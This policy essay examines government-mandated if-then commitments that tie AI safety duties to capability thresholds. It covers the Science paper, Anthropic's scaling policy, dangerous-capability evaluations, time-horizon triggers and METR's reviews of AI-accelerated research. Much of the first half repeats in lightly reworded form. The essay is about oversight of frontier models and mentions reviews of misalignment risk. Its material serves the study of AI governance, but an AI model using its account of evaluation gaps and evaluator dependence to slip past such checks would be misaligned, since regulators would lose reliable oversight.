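# Government-mandated if-then commitments triggered by AI capability milestones

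## What the proposal says and why it is conditional

An if-then commitment is a rule about AI set in advance. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay training or release until certain safety measures are in place. Some companies have made such commitments voluntarily since 2023. In May 2024, 25 researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed in the journal *Science* that governments use the same conditional structure in policy, so that requirements tighten automatically as AI reaches set levels of capability.

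The rules are aimed at frontier developers, the small number of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer or an outside tester runs a dangerous-capability evaluation to find out whether a model could help someone do severe harm. These evaluations range from simple sets of biology questions to laborious laboratory trials in which some novices use the model and others don't. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a duty begins. In a typical example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will introduce stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

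Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, worked through a similar case in his Carnegie Endowment primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice. It must also secure the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained system) so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store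 the model.

### Two proposals in one paper

The *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, contains two conditional proposals, and it is easy to run them together.

*World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a 2024 University of Oxford press release, says governments should adopt policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advances rapidly, without anyone having to pass a new law, and would relax if progress slows.

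The other is addressed to companies. The authors say the major developers should promptly publish if-then commitments "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". These would state the specific safety measures each developer will take if it finds specific red-line capabilities in its own systems. The authors want the commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny. Regulators should then use the best of them as input to standards for every company.

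A government-mandated if-then commitment combines the two proposals, taking legal force and the automatic start from the one to governments, and the pairing of a named capability with a named measure from the one to companies. Neither proposal sets out this combination, so anyone drafting it has to settle some open questions. One is whose capability counts. The government policies would trigger when "AI" reaches a milestone, which seems to refer to the whole field, while a company's commitment depends on what it finds in its own models. If the milestone is field-wide, one developer's breakthrough would put new duties on all its rivals, including those well behind. Another is what "relax" means, since a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon keeps that ability even if progress elsewhere slows. Relaxation more plausibly means that stricter tiers never come into force, or that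 a government that tightened its rules in expectation of fast progress loosens them again.

The AI policy newsletter Transformer set out three arrangements for writing the commitments: companies volunteer them, governments require companies to write and keep them, or governments write them. Only the last two are mandates. The newsletter's commentator preferred the second, arguing that nobody yet knew enough about dangerous capabilities, or how to test for them, to put particular thresholds into law. The *Science* paper goes further, treating the commitments as an interim step towards common standards set by regulators.

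The automatic trigger was one of several demands, and it depends on the others. Someone has to determine when a model has reached a threshold, so the authors asked for fast-acting, expert oversight bodies with far more money. The University of Oxford release compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Regulators and auditors would need access to the models. Developers would have to present safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risk within a stated limit. Safety cases matter a good deal for the trigger because they put the burden of proof on the developer, rather than the regulator, when test results are unclear. The authors also wanted developers to be legally liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. Liability doesn't depend on a capability threshold,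 so it would still apply if the law set the wrong one. Finally, the authors wanted governments to be ready to halt development of the most capable future systems.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both the paper and the standard textbook on AI, described the paper as a call for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". That fairly describes its priorities, though the paper also asks for voluntary commitments in the meantime, which the press release's list of recommendations omits.

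### Where the idea came from

Companies were the first to use the conditional form. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined such a policy in general terms: it specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous until the protections improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had been advising on such policies. It credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter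 with help on framing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven more companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The record from 2023 suggests that if-then commitments were first proposed for companies, although *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says they were first proposed with nation states in mind. METR described its policies as a first step that concerned companies could take themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers". It added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It edited that paragraph a month later, after readers worried that it would seem to say the opposite. Christiano took the same position that October in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). So the people who designed the company version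 meant it for voluntary use and wanted law to follow.

The *Science* paper began as a preprint, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), released the same month. The preprint already has the phrase "if-then" and the request to companies, and it asks regulators for safety standards that depend on what a model can do. The journal version added an automatic trigger and the suggestion that regulators build common standards out of the companies' best commitments. *Science* published it on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second international AI safety summit. The government part of the proposal is therefore newer, and companies had no experience with it to report.

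Four months later Karnofsky gave the general formula, "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays deployment, development or both until the mitigations are ready. Without that delay, a company that reached X with Y unfinished could simply carry on. Karnofsky meant the formula for both companies and regulators, but he wanted companies to go first. They would experiment for a year or two, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation could come once the practices had proved workable, "imaginably" within about two years. In 2024 he thought it too early to prescribe specific commitments by law, whereas the *Science* paper called automatic triggers an urgent priority. Karnofsky's earliest date for regulation has passed by the end of 2026, so the case for waiting now has to rest on how the practices have turned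 out.

### The argument from disagreement

Making the rules conditional lets people agree on them now even if they disagree about when AI will become capable of catastrophic harm. Experts differ widely on the timing, and some doubt that it will happen, so a legislature that waits for them to agree may wait until the harm is under way. But a person who expects such models in two years and a person who expects them in forty can both accept that a model able to coach novices in making biological weapons should not be on open sale. The first expects the rule to bring in real protections soon, while the second, as Karnofsky observes, expects it to amount to little more than running evaluations. If the sceptic is right, companies will have paid for a plan and some regular testing, the only costs that the newsletter Transformer lists before a threshold is reached. Otherwise, the law will already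 be in place, which avoids starting a legislative process that Transformer supposes might take another 24 months.

A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let *p* be the chance that the dangerous capability arrives while the rule is in force. Testing costs *E* in any case. If the capability arrives, the response costs *M* and prevents harm worth *H*. The expected value of the rule is then

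*p*(*H* − *M*) − *E*.

People who disagree about timelines disagree about *p*. They can hold very different values of *p* and still all favour the rule, as long as they agree that *H* is much larger than *M* and that *E* is small. If *H* − *M* is a thousand times *E*, someone who puts *p* at only 1 percent still expects a net gain of nine times the cost of testing. Someone who puts *p* at zero expects to lose only *E*.

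The formula assumes that people agree about *H* and *M* and that everyone will recognise the capability when it arrives, so the argument can fail if either assumption is wrong. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a developer carries out the response without preventing any harm. METR was aware of the problem in 2023. It promised that development would halt in the dangerous cases and continue in the others, but added "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" in parentheses.

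Disagreement about dates can therefore be replaced by disagreement about thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues, who generally favor if-then commitments, warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block coordinated action, as they have in climate negotiations. The best evidence on AI comes from Anthropic, the company that has tried such commitments longest. Reviewing two and a half years of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had hoped its thresholds would create more consensus about risk, but that they mostly had not. The levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful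 models are available by the time such studies finish.

This is a company's explanation of why it loosened its own policy, and it should be read with that in mind. But other developers have had the same difficulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Despite the ambiguity, Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. That is a serious failure for a voluntary policy, which needs the others to join in once the evidence arrives. I think it is a weaker objection to a mandate, which binds the others beforehand.

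## What the proposal says and why it is conditional

An if-then commitment is a rule, set in advance, that if an AI model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, its developer must delay training or release until certain safety measures are in place. Some companies have made such commitments voluntarily since 2023. In May 2024, 25 researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed in the journal *Science* that governments adopt policies with the same conditional structure, so that requirements tighten automatically as AI reaches set levels of capability.

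The rules concern frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer or an outside tester runs a dangerous-capability evaluation to find out whether a model could help somebody do severe harm. The evaluation can range from a simple set of biology questions to a laboratory trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a duty begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical example: if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will introduce stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

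Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, worked through a similar case in his Carnegie Endowment primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store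 the model.

### Two proposals in one paper

The *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, contains two conditional proposals, and it is easy to run them together.

One proposal is that governments adopt policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", as the University of Oxford press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) puts it. Strict requirements would take effect without a new law if AI advances rapidly, and would relax if progress slows.

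The other concerns companies. "To bridge the time until regulations are complete", the major developers should promptly publish if-then commitments, which state the specific safety measures they will take if they find specific red-line capabilities in their own systems. The authors want these commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny. Regulators should then draw on the best of them when setting standards for every company.

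A government-mandated if-then commitment combines the two proposals. It takes legal force and automatic triggering from the proposal to governments, and the pairing of a named capability with a named measure from the proposal to companies. The paper does not draft this combination, and anyone who does must settle some questions it leaves open. One is whose capability counts. The government policies would trigger when "AI" reaches a milestone, which suggests the whole field, while a company's commitment depends on what it finds in its own models. If the milestone applies to the whole field, one developer's breakthrough would put new duties on all its rivals, including those well behind. Another is what it means for requirements to "relax" when progress slows. A model that can coach a novice through making a weapon keeps that ability even if progress elsewhere slows, so relaxation more plausibly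 means that stricter tiers never come into force, or that a government which tightened its rules in expectation of fast progress loosens them again.

Proposals also have to settle who writes the commitments. The AI policy newsletter Transformer described three arrangements: companies volunteer commitments, governments require companies to write and keep them, or governments write them. Only the last two are mandates. The newsletter's commentator preferred the second, arguing that nobody yet knew enough about dangerous capabilities, or how to test for them, to put particular thresholds into law. The proposal in *Science* goes further, with company commitments filling the gap until regulators set common standards.

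The automatic trigger is one of several demands in the proposal, and it depends on the others. Someone has to determine when a model has reached a threshold, so the proposal calls for expert oversight bodies that can act quickly and have far more money. The University of Oxford release compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Regulators and auditors would need access to the models. Developers would have to present safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risk within a stated limit. Safety cases matter a good deal for the trigger because they put the burden of proof on the developer when test results are unclear. Developers would also be legally liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. Liability doesn't require a capability threshold, so it would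 still apply if a drafter had picked the wrong one. The proposal also says governments should be ready to go as far as halting development of the most capable future systems.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper and the standard textbook on AI, described the paper as a call for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". That fairly describes its priorities, but the paper also asks for voluntary commitments in the meantime. The press release's list of recommendations leaves out these commitments.

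### Where the idea came from

Companies were the first to use the conditional form. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the policy commits the company to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outpaces its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined such a policy in general terms, as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous until the protections improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had been advising on such policies. It credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with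 help on framing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven more companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

Sources from 2023 suggest that if-then commitments were first proposed for companies to adopt voluntarily, although the people who designed them wanted law to follow. METR described its policies as a first step that companies could take themselves if they were worried, "rather than designed for policymakers". It also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It edited that paragraph a month later, after readers worried that METR would seem to be saying the opposite. Christiano took the same position that October in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a different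 account, in which the first proposal was meant for nation states.

The *Science* paper began in the same month as a preprint, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The preprint already uses the phrase "if-then", includes the request to companies, and calls for regulators to set safety standards that depend on what a model can do. *Science* published the journal version on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second international AI safety summit. That version added the automatic trigger and the suggestion that regulators build common standards from the companies' best commitments. The government part of the proposal is therefore newer, and companies had no experience with it to report.

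Four months later Karnofsky gave the general formula: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays deployment, development or both until the mitigations are ready. Without that delay, a company that reached X with Y unfinished could simply carry on. Karnofsky meant the formula for both companies and regulators, but he wanted companies to go first. They would experiment for a year or two, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation could come once the practices had proved workable, "imaginably" within about two years. In 2024 he thought it too early to prescribe specific commitments by law, whereas "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," the *Science* paper, called automatic triggers an urgent priority. By the end of 2026, Karnofsky's earliest date for regulation has passed, so the case for waiting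 now has to rest on how the practices have turned out.

### The argument from disagreement

The rules are conditional because experts disagree widely about when AI will become capable of catastrophic harm, and some doubt that it will. A legislature that waits for them to agree may wait until the harm is under way. But a person who expects such models in two years and a person who expects them in forty can both accept that a model able to coach novices in making biological weapons should not be on open sale, so they can write the rule together now. The more worried person expects the rule to bring in real protections soon, while the sceptic, as Karnofsky observes, expects it to amount to little more than running evaluations. If the sceptic is right, companies will have paid for a plan and some regular testing, the only costs that Transformer counts before a model reaches a threshold. If dangerous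 models do arrive soon, the law will already be in place, and legislators won't have to start a process that the newsletter supposes might take another 24 months.

A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let *p* be the chance that the dangerous capability arrives while the rule is in force. Testing costs *E* in any case. If the capability arrives, the response costs *M* and prevents harm worth *H*. The expected value of the rule is then

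*p*(*H* − *M*) − *E*.

People who disagree about timelines assign different values to *p*, but they can still favour the rule if they agree that *H* is much larger than *M* and that *E* is small. If *H* − *M* is a thousand times *E*, someone who puts *p* at only 1 percent expects a net gain of nine times the cost of testing. Someone who puts *p* at zero expects to lose only *E*.

The argument can also fail because the sum assumes that people agree about *H* and *M* and that everyone will recognise the capability when it arrives. It leaves out false alarms, in which a developer takes on the burden of the response without preventing anything. METR acknowledged the problem in 2023, when it said that development would halt in the dangerous cases and continue in the others, adding in parentheses "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

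Disagreement about dates can therefore return as disagreement about thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues, who generally favor if-then commitments, warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block coordinated action, as they have in climate negotiations. The best evidence on AI comes from Anthropic, the company that has tried such commitments longest. Reviewing two and a half years of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds had mostly not created the greater consensus about risk it had hoped for. The levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish,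 more powerful models are available.

This is Anthropic's explanation for loosening its own policy, which is a reason to read it with caution. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes several developers announcing in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Despite the ambiguity, Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. That is a serious failure for a voluntary policy, which needs the others to join in once the evidence arrives. It is a weaker objection to a mandate, which binds them beforehand, although legislators then have to agree on the threshold when they write the law.

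People can also disagree about the cost of the response, which looks small while the threshold is far off. Anthropic could afford the safeguards for its present level, but it warned that one company alone might be unable to implement those it had envisaged for higher levels. It pointed to a report by the research organisation RAND, whose strictest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible". *M* rises with the capability. A developer that accepted the rule when it expected to pay nothing has a strong reason to dispute a test result that is about to prevent a product launch.

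The compromise does not satisfy everyone. Karnofsky concedes that some people who think the risks are huge and imminent will never find such a framework cautious enough, because no test can fully rule out a dangerous capability. He also thinks it is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. People disagree about whether conditional rules win wider support in practice. In 2023 Karnofsky expected a much broader consensus for pausing under set conditions than for pausing immediately, and hoped that good regulation would follow more easily. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critic argued that there had been less appetite for conditional regulation than for direct limits on AI. Karnofsky replied that he had seen roughly no appetite for slowing AI immediately, but admitted that political will for slowing it "as needed" had fallen well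 short of his hopes.

### The "evidence-based" version

In September 2024, people with rather different instincts about regulation made much the same argument. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* during the fight over SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models. It proposed a "blueprint" that maps possible conditions, such as specific model capabilities or demonstrated harms, to candidate policy responses. With such a blueprint, people who disagreed about how likely AI was to increase large-scale cyberattacks might still make progress on what to do about them. The publication Transformer noted the resemblance to if-then commitments, and Dawn Song of Berkeley co-authored both this proposal and the *Science* paper.

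The blueprint is much looser, however, because its responses are candidates for discussion and nothing in it takes effect automatically. If the condition is a demonstrated harm, the duty starts only after someone has been harmed. Bommasani and colleagues also want evidence of risk to meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) called the proposal's milestones, the last of which is the blueprint, "unworkably vague", and argued that existing reports and regulatory efforts could already pass for meeting them. Krueger is another of the *Science* authors. All three worried more that the proposal's standard of evidence would cause delay. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI risk, so a government that demands strong evidence before it requires any disclosure may never get it.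 They compared this to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent years calling for more research.

How much the two camps disagree depends on whether strong evidence of danger is required to pass a law or only to trigger it. If legislators need that evidence before they pass anything, they cannot write the rule early, which is the main advantage of a conditional law. If they can pass the law now and let strong evidence trigger it later, the blueprint and the *Science* proposal are nearly the same, and the remaining dispute is how strong the evidence must be. Under a demanding standard, a model like Anthropic's, which passes the easy tests and gives ambiguous results in the hard ones, would not trigger the response, while a lenient standard would sometimes make developers pay for protections their models did not need.

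## Choosing the trigger and measuring whether it has been reached

A drafter can tie the duty to a specific dangerous capability, a model's general capability score, the computation used to train it, or the speed of AI progress. Most company policies use specific capabilities. Anthropic's also uses speed, and in November 2026 the company announced that it had met that threshold.

### Who the law covers and when the duty begins

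A compute threshold is the easiest of these to apply. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will need before starting it, and an inspector can check the figure against records. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week study in which METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, so a law based only on compute would have missed it.

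Compute is better suited to determining whom the law covers. A statute can require anyone who trains a model above a certain amount of computation to run dangerous-capability evaluations, and then impose the expensive duties based on the results. If the compute threshold is too low, some developers of harmless models pay for unnecessary tests. If the same threshold also triggers the expensive duties, those developers must adopt unnecessary security measures and restrictions, which is a much bigger mistake.

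The law also has to cover models that nobody outside the company can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its top Mythos model. A duty that begins at public release would never apply to such a model, although someone could still steal its weights and staff could use it to build its successor.

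### Naming the capability

The advantage of a specific capability is that it points to the response. If the worry is that a model could coach a novice through making a pathogen, the developer has to stop users from getting the coaching and thieves from getting the weights. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six candidates, which he calls tripwires:

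- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon;
- enabling a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons;
- dramatically increasing what professional persuaders achieve per dollar, for example in votes changed;
- dramatically improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme;
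- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities;
- automating or dramatically accelerating research on AI itself.

A legislature could borrow Karnofsky's criteria as well as his list. He looked for capabilities with a plausible route to very large harm, meaning a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability also had to be one that might arrive fairly soon. The protections had to be difficult, because if a company can remove a risk quickly and cheaply, it should do so as soon as the risk looks plausible, and no conditional rule is needed. Karnofsky also considered whether people would adapt. Help with large-scale fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their fraud detection after the early incidents.

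Karnofsky offered his list of six triggers as a sketch, and none of the threat analysis behind it had yet been published as an in-depth report. Four of the six depend on the word "dramatically", which is too vague for a statute. The company policies he quotes are similarly vague. Google's threshold was a model "significantly enabling a non-expert", OpenAI's was "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's was access that would "substantially increase the risk" of catastrophic harm. The typical threshold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still depends on whether a model can meaningfully help novices. A company can interpret its own wording when the time comes, but a regulator who has to defend a finding in court needs a number beforehand, such as the 10 percent chance of success in Karnofsky's earlier example.

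A list of named dangers may also leave out the one that matters. A general capability score avoids this problem because it rises whichever danger the model turns out to pose. The best-known score is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. But the score does not indicate which protection to put in place, since a model might complete programming tasks that would take a skilled human a month and still be of little use in a laboratory.

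The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, far below the level of current models, so it matters more for interpreting the historical trend than for setting a new threshold. A general score is probably most useful as a trigger for closer tests of specific capabilities.

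### Shown, or not ruled out

A model that completes a dangerous task in a fair test can do that task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or stopped too soon. Easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests.

Testers then need harder tests, and they can run out of them. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not get one. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

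The wording of the legal test therefore affects developers' incentive to test thoroughly. Under "capability shown", the duty begins when somebody demonstrates the dangerous ability. Developers then have a reason to test weakly, because a test that misses the ability doesn't trigger the duty. Under "capability not ruled out", the duty begins unless the developer can make a good case that the ability is absent, so weak testing makes the duty more likely to apply. The second wording fits the burden of proof in the *Science* proposal. It also produces more false alarms, and it may come to cover every frontier model as tests become too easy for new models.

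Anthropic already uses something like the second wording for chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026, according to a report carried by the trading platform Webull, the company was acting as though its models could significantly help people seeking such weapons.

Karnofsky's "limit evals" could keep a trigger based on danger being "not ruled out" from always being met. A limit eval is the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task of equal difficulty. Such a test is slow and expensive, but developers can design cheaper tests of the skills needed to pass it. Poor performance on one of these is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the model does well on the limit eval itself, no practical way remains to find out whether it is dangerous,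 and Karnofsky argues that one should assume a strong possibility that it is and act accordingly. A statute could name the limit eval in advance, then presume that a model lacks the capability if it does poorly on a cheaper test and that it is dangerous if it does well on the limit eval. The developer would have to show that its testers had made a competent effort to elicit the model's best performance.

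### Who does the measuring

The developer sees the model first and knows it best, but also has the most to lose if the model is found to have the capability. Its argument that a capability is absent can be weak. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

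Outside evaluators have depended heavily on the company they were evaluating. For its September review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on it. Anthropic had even more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because it could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Nothing here suggests that Anthropic abused its position, but a regulator could hardly base a legal finding on a document that the regulated company could suppress.

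In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in September for companies to slow down. His plan included embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations on these terms. That would fix much of the information problem, but the evaluators would still be there at the company's invitation. A government body can compel access and read trade secrets without publishing them, though it needs staff who understand what they are reading. It is probably sensible for outside specialists to do much of the testing and for the regulator, with a legal right to all the evidence, to make the formal finding.

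### How early the trigger has to be

Because tests miss things and protections take time to build, the *Science* paper asks for large safety margins. A simple formula gives an idea of how large:

trigger level = danger level / 2^(*L*/*D*)

Here *L* is the number of months a developer needs to prepare the response, and *D* is the number of months the capability takes to double, so the capability will double *L*/*D* times during the preparation.

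Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a skilled human 160 hours, though nobody has established such a danger level. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as measured on METR's largely software-based tasks. The older doubling time was about 210 days, or seven months, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

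| Doubling time | Trigger if the response takes 6 months | Trigger if the response takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 50 hours | about 16 hours |
| 7 months | about 88 hours | about 49 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues report that public models already reach up to 27 hours. At the faster rate, they would reach 160 hours in a little over nine months. A developer that needed twelve months to prepare would then finish nearly three months late, even if it started now. At the slower rate, the developer would have about eighteen months.

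A legislature that assumed the old rate would have set the twelve-month trigger at 49 hours. With capability doubling every 3.6 months, the developer would have had about six months' warning instead of twelve. This was an easy mistake to make. ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so a fixed number in a statute would have gone out of date twice in two years.

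The trigger also needs a margin for measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours might be at 62, well past the 50-hour trigger. Allowing for that error lowers the trigger to about 22 hours, which public models have also passed.

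The best argument for tracking the speed of progress as well as its level is that if *D* shrinks, every margin a drafter has calculated shrinks with it. The regulator could recalculate the triggers each year, or the law could make a sharp acceleration a trigger itself.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a trigger in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that can be reached in either of two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate.

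Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will bring still greater acceleration.

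Doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, put their personal speed-up from its best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

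In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the unpublished version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR calls the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed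 it.

METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. Most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

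Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could undermine safety. But METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

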